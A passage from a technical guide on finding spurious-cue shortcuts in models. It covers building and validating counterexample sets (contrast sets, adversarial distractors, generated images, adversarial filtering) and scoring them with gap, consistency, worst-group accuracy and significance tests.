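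In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) searched inside a network instead. They used one trained to withstand barely visible changes to images, because people find its internal features easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they took the five features that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. People then looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the feature was part of the object. They marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, including rippling water for otters. All 89 models the researchers then tested did worse on images with weak spurious cues.

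The human judgement is hard to do without, because the same feature can be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. A daisy classifier should look for flowers, but flowers are a spurious cue for monarch butterflies.

For text, *UNMASK* uses a language model to search for possible shortcuts. The model receives batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically required by the task. It must write each pattern as a rule that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. An evaluator can then count how often the pattern occurs with each label, just as for a word.

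### A cue in the data may not be a shortcut in the model

The counts and partial-input baselines describe the data, so they show only that a model could have learned a shortcut. A model that sees the whole input may have learned something better.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to close this gap by dividing test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But a model that used the cues exactly as the classifier did would have scored zero on the hard items, so the best model was doing much more than that. The hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues.

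In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a more direct test. They took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, and the new one puts her on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignores premises would still answer "contradiction".

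RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 73% on the 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. It was evidently using the premises, despite its training data, but its accuracy was only 42% on items that the edit changed from neutral to entailed. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

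In a recent case, two groups of models treated the same cue differently. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's work and says which step went wrong. In 311 logs from a text game, the test's builders had inserted an error into each run, which had the side effect of ending the agent's written reasoning there. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning therefore gives the right answer 99.7% of the time.

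GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, prompted without special training, scored between 56% and 59%, so they were clearly not making full use of this cue. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. Two smaller models fine-tuned on the test's own labels scored at least 99.7% before the same change and between 31 and 99 points lower after it. An audit of the data alone would have raised the same concern about all five models.

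### When the training data are closed

Evaluators cannot count cues in the training data if developers do not release them, and counting is impractical if the data are very large. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) makes the point about size for models that handle both images and text, since nobody can label every possible cue in a web-sized collection. In either case, the evaluator has to guess at a correlation in the training data and look for its effects in the model's answers.

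In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject areas and answer based on the pattern. A sentence pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

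They first showed that this can happen with known training data by training OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The 13-billion-parameter version then completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern and 93% when an antonym changed the meaning, but only 40% when the facts appeared in a pattern from another subject area. With complete nonsense in the usual pattern, the score fell to 13%, so the Paris example is not typical.

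For a model with unknown training data, the procedure has three steps:

1. Take sentence patterns from a public dataset that the model may have trained on.
2. Fill each pattern with the test items, and make further versions with synonyms, antonyms, random words and a paraphrase.
3. For each item, treat the patterns that the model answers correctly as familiar and the others as unfamiliar, then compare its scores on the altered versions.

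If the model relies on the pattern, it should do well on familiar patterns, even when the words make no sense, and much worse on unfamiliar ones. If it has memorised that Paris goes with France, it should do well on both.

On a sentiment task, GPT-4o's score on the synonym versions fell from 69% with familiar patterns to 36% with unfamiliar ones. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that the model had trained on the dataset. There are two further reasons for caution. First, the procedure defines an unfamiliar pattern as one on which the model has already failed, so any model that is sensitive to wording would show some drop. Second, OLMo-2-7B, the only model known to have trained on these data, scored 85% with synonyms in familiar patterns but 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. By the paper's criteria, that looks more like reliance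 on particular words than on sentence patterns.

### Writing the hypothesis down

A usable hypothesis names the cue, the wrong answer the cue should lead to, the items on which this should happen, and a result that would count against the hypothesis. "The model relies on biases in the data" is too vague to test because almost any error would fit it. The table gives hypotheses of the usable kind for two cues from this section.

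| Part of the hypothesis | Sleep in NLI | Counting objects in a video |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The hypothesis describes someone as asleep | The question asks how many objects of some kind there are |
| Predicted wrong answer | Contradiction | 2 |
| Affected items | Pairs whose premise also shows the person asleep, so that entailment is right | Videos in which the correct number is not 2 |
| Result that would refute it | The model accepts these pairs as often as similar ones about sitting or standing | Wrong answers are no more often 2 than other numbers equally far from the truth |

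The last row needs a comparison because models make mistakes for many reasons. It also needs to be written before the test, because afterwards it is easy to interpret the results as consistent with the hypothesis.

Predicting a single wrong answer can be too strict a test for a shortcut. The fine-tuned models in Xu and Gao's experiment depended on where the reasoning stopped, but when the stopping point moved, at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new one. Most of the new errors were at other steps after the real mistake. A researcher who had predicted only that the answers would follow the cue would have wrongly concluded that these models did not use the shortcut. Xu and Gao also measured how much accuracy fell and compared it with a control. The same added text lowered one model's accuracy by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, compared with at least 30 afterwards.

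## Building counterexamples and checking that they are valid

After writing down a hypothesis, an evaluator needs cue-conflicting items. Ordinary data often contain few of these, so evaluators write new items, edit old ones or search large collections for rare ones. Any of these methods can produce bad items, and a model's failure on a bad item provides no evidence about its shortcuts.

### Templates and small edits

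Templates, the method used to build HANS, give the most control because the grammar of a sentence pattern determines the correct answer for every item made from it. The main drawback is narrow coverage. HANS has only 30 patterns, and its sentences are mostly short and not much like the text people write.

Making small edits to existing test items keeps counterexamples close to real text. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its creators, to change test items slightly so that the right answer changed. An item's edited versions form its *contrast set*. Small edits leave most of the original cues in place, so a model that relies on one of those cues will tend to repeat its old answer.

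One of their pairs tests a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks. In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes how they demanded talks. A parser that relies on the words "demanded talks with" will treat both sentences alike and get one wrong. The parser they tested got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs, although it scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test.

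Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The work mainly required expert time. Most datasets took one to three minutes per item, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, but the parsing items took about 15 minutes each. They advise against using crowd workers, who may not know what the dataset is for. They also doubted that software could make the harder edits, because a program that can reliably edit an item so that its right answer changes must already be able to do the task.

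A contrast set does not necessarily test a particular cue, because one edit may affect several. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend recording the type of each edit as it is made. For example, in DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, questions about which of two events came first usually follow the order of events in the passage, which is a spurious cue. The model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, was 47.3 on edits that changed the order or the dates and 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning. The overall score of 54.2 does not show this difference.

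### Added distractors

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions by copying words from a Wikipedia passage. They left the correct answer in the passage and added a sentence that suggested a wrong one. In one example, the system had to name the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer was John Elway. They added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage. A system that had answered correctly before the change then answered "Jeff Dean."

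They made these sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and some other words with their opposites.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another person's name.
3. Combine the changed question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have three more reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

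Jia and Liang tested sixteen systems, which had an average F1 of 75.4 on the original passages. The average fell to about 47 when they added one approved sentence chosen at random, and to 36.4 when they tried up to five sentences and kept the one that lowered each system's score most. In 96.6% of the cases where one of their four main systems was right before the change and wrong after it, the system took its answer from the added sentence, as would be expected if it relied on a word-matching shortcut.

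The main drawback is that the added sentences are all alike. When Jia and Liang retrained one system on similar items, its F1 on the test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, and the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a version that makes these patterns harder to learn by placing the added sentence at a random position and using more fake answers.

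### Rare natural items and generated images

An evaluator can avoid artificial items by searching existing data for exceptions to the shortcut. After finding that rippling water was a spurious cue for otters, Wang and colleagues ranked ImageNet's otter pictures by how strongly the network's spurious features responded to them. Each picture's score is the average response of those features, measured in standard deviations from the mean for otters. The lowest-ranked pictures show otters on land.

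These pictures lack the usual cue, but they don't necessarily contain a cue for another animal, so the method can show that accuracy drops but doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give. The ranking can also reveal faulty items. In some classes, models did worse on pictures where the cue was strong, and many of those pictures had the wrong label or showed several objects.

For text, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) selected items in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* on which the cue points to a wrong answer. In the training data of a multiple-choice common-sense test, options containing the word "fountain" were right more often than expected by chance. A test question with "fountain" in a wrong option therefore counted as hard, as long as none of its other words pointed to the right one.

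The main drawback is that few items qualify. Ross and colleagues ended up with 372 hard questions of this kind and 333 hard NLI items from SNLI. SNLI's training data contain 3,496 features associated with a label, nearly all of them words, and every test item whose cues disagreed had to be dropped. Some of the cues may also be chance associations, because Ross and colleagues accepted any word with a z-statistic above 2. The highest in the common-sense data was 3.5, for "fountain", which is weak evidence for a word found by checking a whole vocabulary.

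Image generators can supply as many exceptions as an evaluator wants. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. They filled in a standard prompt with a fur colour, breed, pose, place and time of day. In one version, most of the bulldogs in the training pictures are in a jungle and most of the dachshunds are on a mountain. All the test bulldogs are on mountains, so a model that relies on the background should label them dachshunds.

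A standard image classifier scored 66% on this version. It scored 47% on another, in which one pair of breeds swaps its two usual backgrounds with the other pair. Random guessing would score 25% on either.

The main drawback is uncertainty about what the pictures show. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so Lynch and colleagues ran a captioning program and kept only pictures whose captions contained key words such as "dog". This removes pictures of an empty beach, but a caption containing "dog" does not confirm that the dog is a corgi.

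### Items chosen because a model fails them

All the methods above start from a cue, or at least a change that someone can describe. Another approach starts from a model, called the *adversary*, and keeps the items it gets wrong. This greatly changes what the scores mean. Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 items right and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher uses A as the adversary and keeps only the 100 items it got wrong, A scores 0% and B about 90%, although they were equally accurate on the full set.

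To build Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a label and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but would fool a model. The workers saw the model's answer immediately and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a hypothesis fooled the model, at least two other people checked the label.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral". The worker guessed that the word "believed" caused the error. That may be right, but nobody designed the item to test this word, and a single error can't confirm the guess.

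The adversary was BERT in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The table shows the percent accuracy of one BERT and one RoBERTa model, both trained only on SNLI and MNLI.

| Model | MNLI | Round 1 (adversary: BERT) | Round 2 (adversary: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (adversary: RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

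This BERT model was the adversary in round 1, so its score there is zero by design. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI and in round 1 but lower in the two rounds that targeted RoBERTa, so those two rounds alone would wrongly make BERT look like the better model.

How much counterexamples built against one model affect others depends on the weakness they exploit. Jia and Liang also searched for meaningless ten-word strings that would lower one system's score as much as possible. Strings chosen against one system cut its F1 to 7.6, but three other systems still scored 54 to 61. Grammatical distractors chosen against the same system carried over much better, leaving it with 27.3 and the other three with 33 to 40. The distractors exploit word matching, a weakness the systems share, while the strings seem to exploit peculiarities of one system.

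### How adversarial filtering changes rankings

Researchers can also let a program choose the items. Phang and colleagues studied AFLite, a filtering algorithm that works as follows:

1. Partly train the adversary on the task and use it to convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only these numbers.
3. Remove the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeat with the rest until few more drop out.

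They applied it to the evaluation items of four datasets, two for NLI and two for common-sense questions, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of MNLI items, but none scored above 45% on the items left by the strongest adversary. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. The models' scores on these items were so close that a few items could change their order, and the rankings varied widely between adversaries.

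Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this instability is noise, because models that are nearly guessing will rank almost at random. But noise cannot explain why nearly all models fell several places, and none rose, when the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model. Only the weakest models did not fall, because they already ranked at the bottom.

Filtering also tended to keep items whose labels were disputed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed about the items that remained. The researchers could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. All three are to be expected, because a better model makes a larger share of its errors on items with doubtful labels.

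Filtering with a weak adversary may leave a more useful test set. The weakest models did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the adversary grew stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple shortcuts, so filtering with a weak model keeps items that contradict those shortcuts. Strong adversaries answer such items correctly, so the filter removes them.

### The case for adversarial sets

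The best argument for adversarial sets is that they can expose weaknesses nobody has thought of, whereas every method that starts from a cue requires someone to have found the cue first. Nie and colleagues' crowd workers needed no theory of how the models failed. About 8% of their attempts in the second round and 9% in the third produced confirmed errors, even though the models had already trained on items from earlier rounds. When a set becomes too easy, researchers can collect another round against a newer model.

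The items can also be sound and useful. An expert who read 500 items from each ANLI round questioned the quality of only 3% to 4%. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised the model's accuracy on a separate numerical reasoning test from 62% to 81% and left its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI almost unchanged. Phang and colleagues found that the ANLI items were harder for all the models they tried, and that the strongest models still did best.

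Sorting the items afterwards recovers some of the missing detail. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled all three of ANLI's development sets by the kinds of reasoning they require. These labels can show that a model is bad at numbers, for instance, but not which cue it used instead of calculating. A researcher would need a targeted set to identify the cue.

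Phang and colleagues accept adversarial sets with some conditions. They recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the adversary's own score to judge how hard a set is. For disputed items, they suggest collecting more human labels and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

### Does filtering remove cues or hide them?

Even a test set built to defeat a model can contain cues to the answers. Nie and colleagues trained two RoBERTa models on ANLI and other NLI data, one with only the hypotheses and one with the premises as well. On ANLI's first round, the hypothesis-only model scored 49.7% and the full model 73.8%. On the second, the scores were 46.3% and 48.9%, and on the third, 42.8% and 44.4%. The premises therefore added less than three points in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues read this small gain as a sign of how hard those rounds are. But the hypothesis-only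 scores were well above the 33% expected from guessing, which shows that the hypotheses still give away some of the answers.

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) make a broader argument against filtering. They say that no filter removes every cue and that models can learn from the faint ones that remain. Filtering the training data therefore makes reliance on cues harder to detect and study without ending it. They propose the opposite approach, training a model only on "biased" items, where the usual patterns lead to the right answer, and testing it only on "anti-biased" items, where they do not.

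They identified anti-biased items in three ways: items a model kept getting wrong during training, items a partial-input baseline got wrong, and items whose label was in the minority among similar items. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the biased items from four datasets. Its accuracy on the anti-biased test items was on average 8, 16 and 33 points lower, respectively, than when it was trained on all the data.

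HANS can be used to check the third method because its items were not selected that way. RoBERTa-large scored 56.5% on the non-entailed HANS items after training on all of MNLI, 55.7% after training on a random 79% of it, and 2.9% after training on a 79% subset that contained only biased items. The items left out of the biased subset had evidently reduced the model's reliance on word overlap, even though nobody had chosen them for that purpose.

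The proposal also has weaknesses. It measures how a model copes with one-sided training data, so it reveals little about a finished model trained on other data. RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of the tested model, sorted the items. This raises the same fairness problem as other model-selected sets, though a different model, DeBERTa, showed similar drops. Collecting items that a model keeps getting wrong also brings in mislabelled ones.

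### A checklist for validity

Whatever the method, the items need checking before anyone scores a model on them. The five checks below catch different faults.

| Check | Failure it catches | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | The item does not have the answer its builder intended, so a good model loses points | Ask people to label the items without seeing the intended answer |
| Plausible wording | The model reacts to odd or absurd text | Ask readers to rate how natural the items are |
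| Human accuracy | The item confuses everyone | Have people who did not write the items answer both old and new ones |
| Matched difficulty | The new items are longer, rarer or blurrier, so scores fall without any shortcut | Add control items made the same way, on which the cue points to the right answer |
| No new cue | The construction itself gives away the answer | Train a partial-input baseline on the new items, and vary their position and wording |

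Labels need careful checking now that language models write many of the items. For *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models edit texts so that the right label would change, then asked 90 people to label samples of the edited texts. Depending on the model and method, people judged that the label had changed for 62% to 87% of news articles classified by topic, but only 42% to 73% of film reviews. Even the best combination of model and method therefore failed on more than a quarter of the film reviews.

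For SNLI the figure was 100%, but any change of label counted. An item meant to become a contradiction would have passed even if it had become neutral, and its label would then be wrong in a counterexample set.

Using a second language model as the judge did not solve the problem. Even the best type of judge differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points. The judges accepted too few of the SNLI edits and usually too many of the film reviews. The people agreed with one another only moderately, so their labels are an imperfect standard. The language models in the study are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

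Evaluators can add further checks, as *UNMASK* does. GPT-4o removes a cue from an item while trying to keep the right label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model judges whether the edit kept the meaning. Rejected edits go back with comments for another attempt. Because a language model judges the meaning, people should still check at least a sample of the accepted edits. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If people find five wrong labels among 50 items, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will score only 90%.

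Checking a sample of counterexamples lets researchers estimate the number of errors in the full set, but it doesn't remove errors outside the sample. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 SNLI edits by Google's Gemini. People reviewed a random 10% of them, so any errors in the other 2,700 remain.

Valid counterexamples are even harder to build in specialist subjects. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six language models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical question that would make a particular wrong option correct. One model succeeded by raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubles the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Another attempt failed because the model only changed the sex of a patient with a bowel disease from male to female, which didn't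 affect the answer.

Only 228 of 900 attempts passed, but this is a rough measure of the quality of the edits. An attempt passed only if the same model then chose the new answer, so a good edit could fail because the model answered badly. The target answer was the first option that differed from the model's original answer, and for some questions no small change would make that option correct. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

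Readers can judge fairly quickly whether wording is plausible. For *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of texts such as personal statements, annotators rated GPT-4o's writing at 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.79 for coherence. They gave an average of 4.44 for how likely it was that the same person would have written the altered version if one fact about that person had been different. However, the texts expressed the intended facts 94% of the time, so a small share had the wrong content despite being well written.

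Human accuracy should be measured with people who did not write the items. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets. On three of them, human scores fell by 0.4 to 3 points, while model scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. On the fourth, Quoref, which asks what pronouns and descriptions refer to, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop may come from harder or less clear items.

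Scoring each item by its worst result across several versions makes this comparison misleading. People's F1 on Jia and Liang's passages was 92.6 before the change and 89.2 with one random added sentence, but 79.5 when the researchers counted the worst result from up to five versions. Most of the human errors were unrelated to the added sentence. Someone who makes random errors on 7% of items would get all five versions right only about 70% of the time. Random errors also lower a model's worst-of-five score, so the result with one random sentence is the better measure of the shortcut.

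Edits can introduce new cues, which are easy to miss because they can make a model look better. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model relies on word overlap by turning entailed NLI pairs into contradictions, mostly by adding "not" to the hypothesis. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" will get these items right and seem not to rely on overlap. Training a hypothesis-only baseline on unedited items and some of the edited ones, then testing it on the remaining edited items, would reveal the problem. The evaluator could then use other edits, such as swapping the subject and object.

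## Scoring a counterexample set

A model's total number of right answers on a counterexample set can hide evidence that it relies on a shortcut. The table shows results for four imaginary models on a set with two possible answers, where half of the items are cue-aligned and half are cue-conflicting.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on aligned items | 100% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
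| Accuracy on conflicting items | 0% | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Aligned minus conflicting | 100 points | 0 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| Share of errors that match the shortcut | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Pairs with both items right | 0% | 25% | 56% | 52% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 50% | 75% | 55% |

The row on pairs assumes that each conflicting item is an edited version of an aligned one and that a model's errors on the two are unrelated.

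A and B have the same overall accuracy, and so do C and D, but only A and D do much worse when the cue misleads. B could be guessing. C gets a quarter of the items wrong whether or not the cue misleads, so its errors need an explanation other than the cue.

### The gap between the two halves

The most direct measure of reliance is accuracy on the aligned items minus accuracy on the conflicting ones. Suppose a model follows the shortcut on a share *s* of the items and otherwise uses a rule that is right with probability *q*. It scores *s* + (1 − *s*)*q* on the aligned half and (1 − *s*)*q* on the conflicting half, so the gap is *s*. By this calculation, D follows the shortcut on 40% of the items and gets about 92% of the rest right. The calculation holds only if the two halves are otherwise equally difficult.

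A gap of zero does not show that a model can do the task. B has no gap because it gets half of each set wrong. Ross and colleagues took a smaller gap as a sign of less reliance when they compared models trained with and without written explanations. By that standard alone, B would be as good as C, so the gap should be reported with the two scores used to calculate it.

A large gap can also come from something other than the cue. In HANS, "entailment" is the right answer on every aligned item and the wrong one on every conflicting item, so a model that always answers "entailment" would score exactly like A. To check for this, an evaluator can add entailed and non-entailed pairs that share few words. If a model scores 80% on entailed pairs and 40% on non-entailed pairs, whether the pairs share many words or few, its 40-point gap reflects a preference for one label. Subtracting the gap without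 the cue from the gap with it gives a better estimate of the cue's effect.

### Errors that match the shortcut

The share of errors that match the shortcut's answer is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. If a task has *k* possible answers, random errors on conflicting items would match the shortcut's answer 1/(*k* − 1) of the time, or a third with four options. The 96.6% that Jia and Liang found with their added sentences is persuasive because the reading systems could have taken a wrong answer from anywhere in the passage.

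When there are only two answers, every error on a conflicting item automatically matches the shortcut. The share of all errors that fall on conflicting items is then a more useful figure, provided the halves are the same size. That share is 90% for D but 50% for B and C. However, it doesn't reflect the number of errors. A model that makes two errors on 1,000 items, both on conflicting items, gets 100%, just like A.

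### Consistency across pairs

When a set contains original items and edited versions, an evaluator can count how often a model gets an original and all its edited versions right. Gardner and colleagues call this consistency. On film reviews, their model scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, but it got both versions right in only 77.8% of pairs.

Consistency is harder with larger groups. A model with 90% accuracy and independent errors gets 81% of pairs completely right, but only 53% of groups of six. The contrast sets for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, average almost five edits per original, so the 59.0% consistency there is not comparable with the 77.8% on film reviews.

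Consistency also depends on accuracy, and *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) works out the limits. If a model gets *a* items right across *n* pairs, the number of pairs with both right is at most *a*/2, rounded down. It is at least *a* − *n*, or zero if that is negative, because each wrong answer affects only one pair.

They then ask how consistent an equally accurate model would be if its right answers fell at random. The probability that exactly *c* pairs are completely right is

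P(*c* | *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*)

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. The first term chooses the pairs with both items right, the second chooses the pairs with one item right, and the power of 2 covers which item that is. The denominator counts every way to get *a* items right. Adding the probabilities for all values up to the model's own *c* gives its *relative consistency*. For example, a model with 8 right answers across five pairs must have three or four complete pairs. Three has a probability of 40/45 and four a probability of 5/45, so the relative consistency is 89% for a model with three and 100% for a model with four.

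Relative consistency distinguishes two of Gardner and colleagues' models that have almost the same raw consistency. Their parser has a raw consistency of 17.3%, and their model for ROPES, a reading test, has 17.6%. Johnson and Marasović calculate a relative consistency of nearly 0% for the parser and 97.8% for the ROPES model.

A shortcut that treats both sentences in a pair alike would produce a low figure like the parser's. The parser's accuracy was 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones, which implies that it got both sentences right in 26 of the 150 pairs, exactly one right in 114, and neither right in 10. If its correct answers had been spread at random over all 300 sentences, it would have got both right in about 46 pairs.

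A high relative consistency is weaker evidence. As Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, the formula treats all items as equally difficult. If an easy passage makes both of its questions easy, a model will get both right in more pairs than expected by chance, even if it sometimes uses the cue. A poor model can also have a high relative consistency. One model scored 95.2% but got both items right in only 8.0% of pairs.

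### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious cues, describes it as the most common measure of robustness to such cues. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) report large differences between average and worst-group accuracy for models with standard training.

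| Dataset | Task | Cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 97.3% | 60.0% | 56 of 4,795 |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% | 1,521 of 206,175 |

On the training data, every group's accuracy was at least 99.9%. Only new items revealed the weakness.

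Taking the lowest of several scores makes the measure sensitive to noise. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of six groups, and each group has 50 test items, the lowest observed score will average about 73%.

The worst group may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the cue. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) therefore also reports *minority-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group with the fewest training items. That group stays the same across models even when the worst group changes. The two are usually the same group, since the minority group is usually one in which the cue misleads.

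A group's average can hide differences within it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species in the minority group of Waterbirds. On the original data, one debiasing method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the change.

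### Confidence intervals and paired tests

All these scores are estimates because they come from a limited number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 75% on 1,000 items, the interval is about 72% to 78%.

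The standard error of the gap between scores on two separate sets of items is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. It is large when either set is small. Ross and colleagues had 76 easy NLI items and 333 hard ones. If a model scored 90% on the easy items and 70% on the hard ones, the 95% interval for its 20-point gap would run from about 12 to 28 points.

The simple formula for standard error fails for scores at or near 0% and 100%, which are common on counterexample sets. If a model gets none of 50 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval gives a range of 0% to 7% for the same result. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this interval for pairs of sentences that differ slightly.

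Two models that answer the same items need a different method, because they tend to find the same items hard. McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose a developer applies a debiasing method and tests the old and new models on 200 conflicting items:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 100 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 24 | 66 |

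Accuracy rises from 55% to 62%. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 24, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 13² / 34 ≈ 4.97

This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and *p* is about 0.03. A test that ignored the pairing would give a *p* of about 0.15, so the developer might wrongly dismiss the improvement.

When two methods disagree on only a few items, an exact calculation is safer. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods disagree on 9 of 20 items, and the new one is right on 8 of those. If each were equally likely to win a disagreement, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04. Five disagreements are too few for significance at the 5% level, because even a 5–0 split has a two-sided probability of 0.06.

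Language models add another source of uncertainty because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this uncertainty from that due to the choice of questions, and finds that the variation between answers is usually larger when models are compared on the same questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect it. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

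Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable answer, also removes most of the randomness. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the score. Suppose a model gives the shortcut's answer with 60% probability on every conflicting item and the right answer otherwise. It would score about 40% with ordinary sampling but 0% at temperature zero.

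### Why 1,000 items from one template are not 1,000 observations

The formula for the standard error assumes independent items. A model that misunderstands one passive sentence will probably misunderstand the next 999 from the same template, so the other 999 add little information. If a group has *m* items and the average correlation between their scores is ρ, it gives about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent items. For 1,000 items with a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent items.

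Miller calculates *clustered* standard errors, which account for how much scores within a group rise and fall together. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the correction has to be estimated from the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

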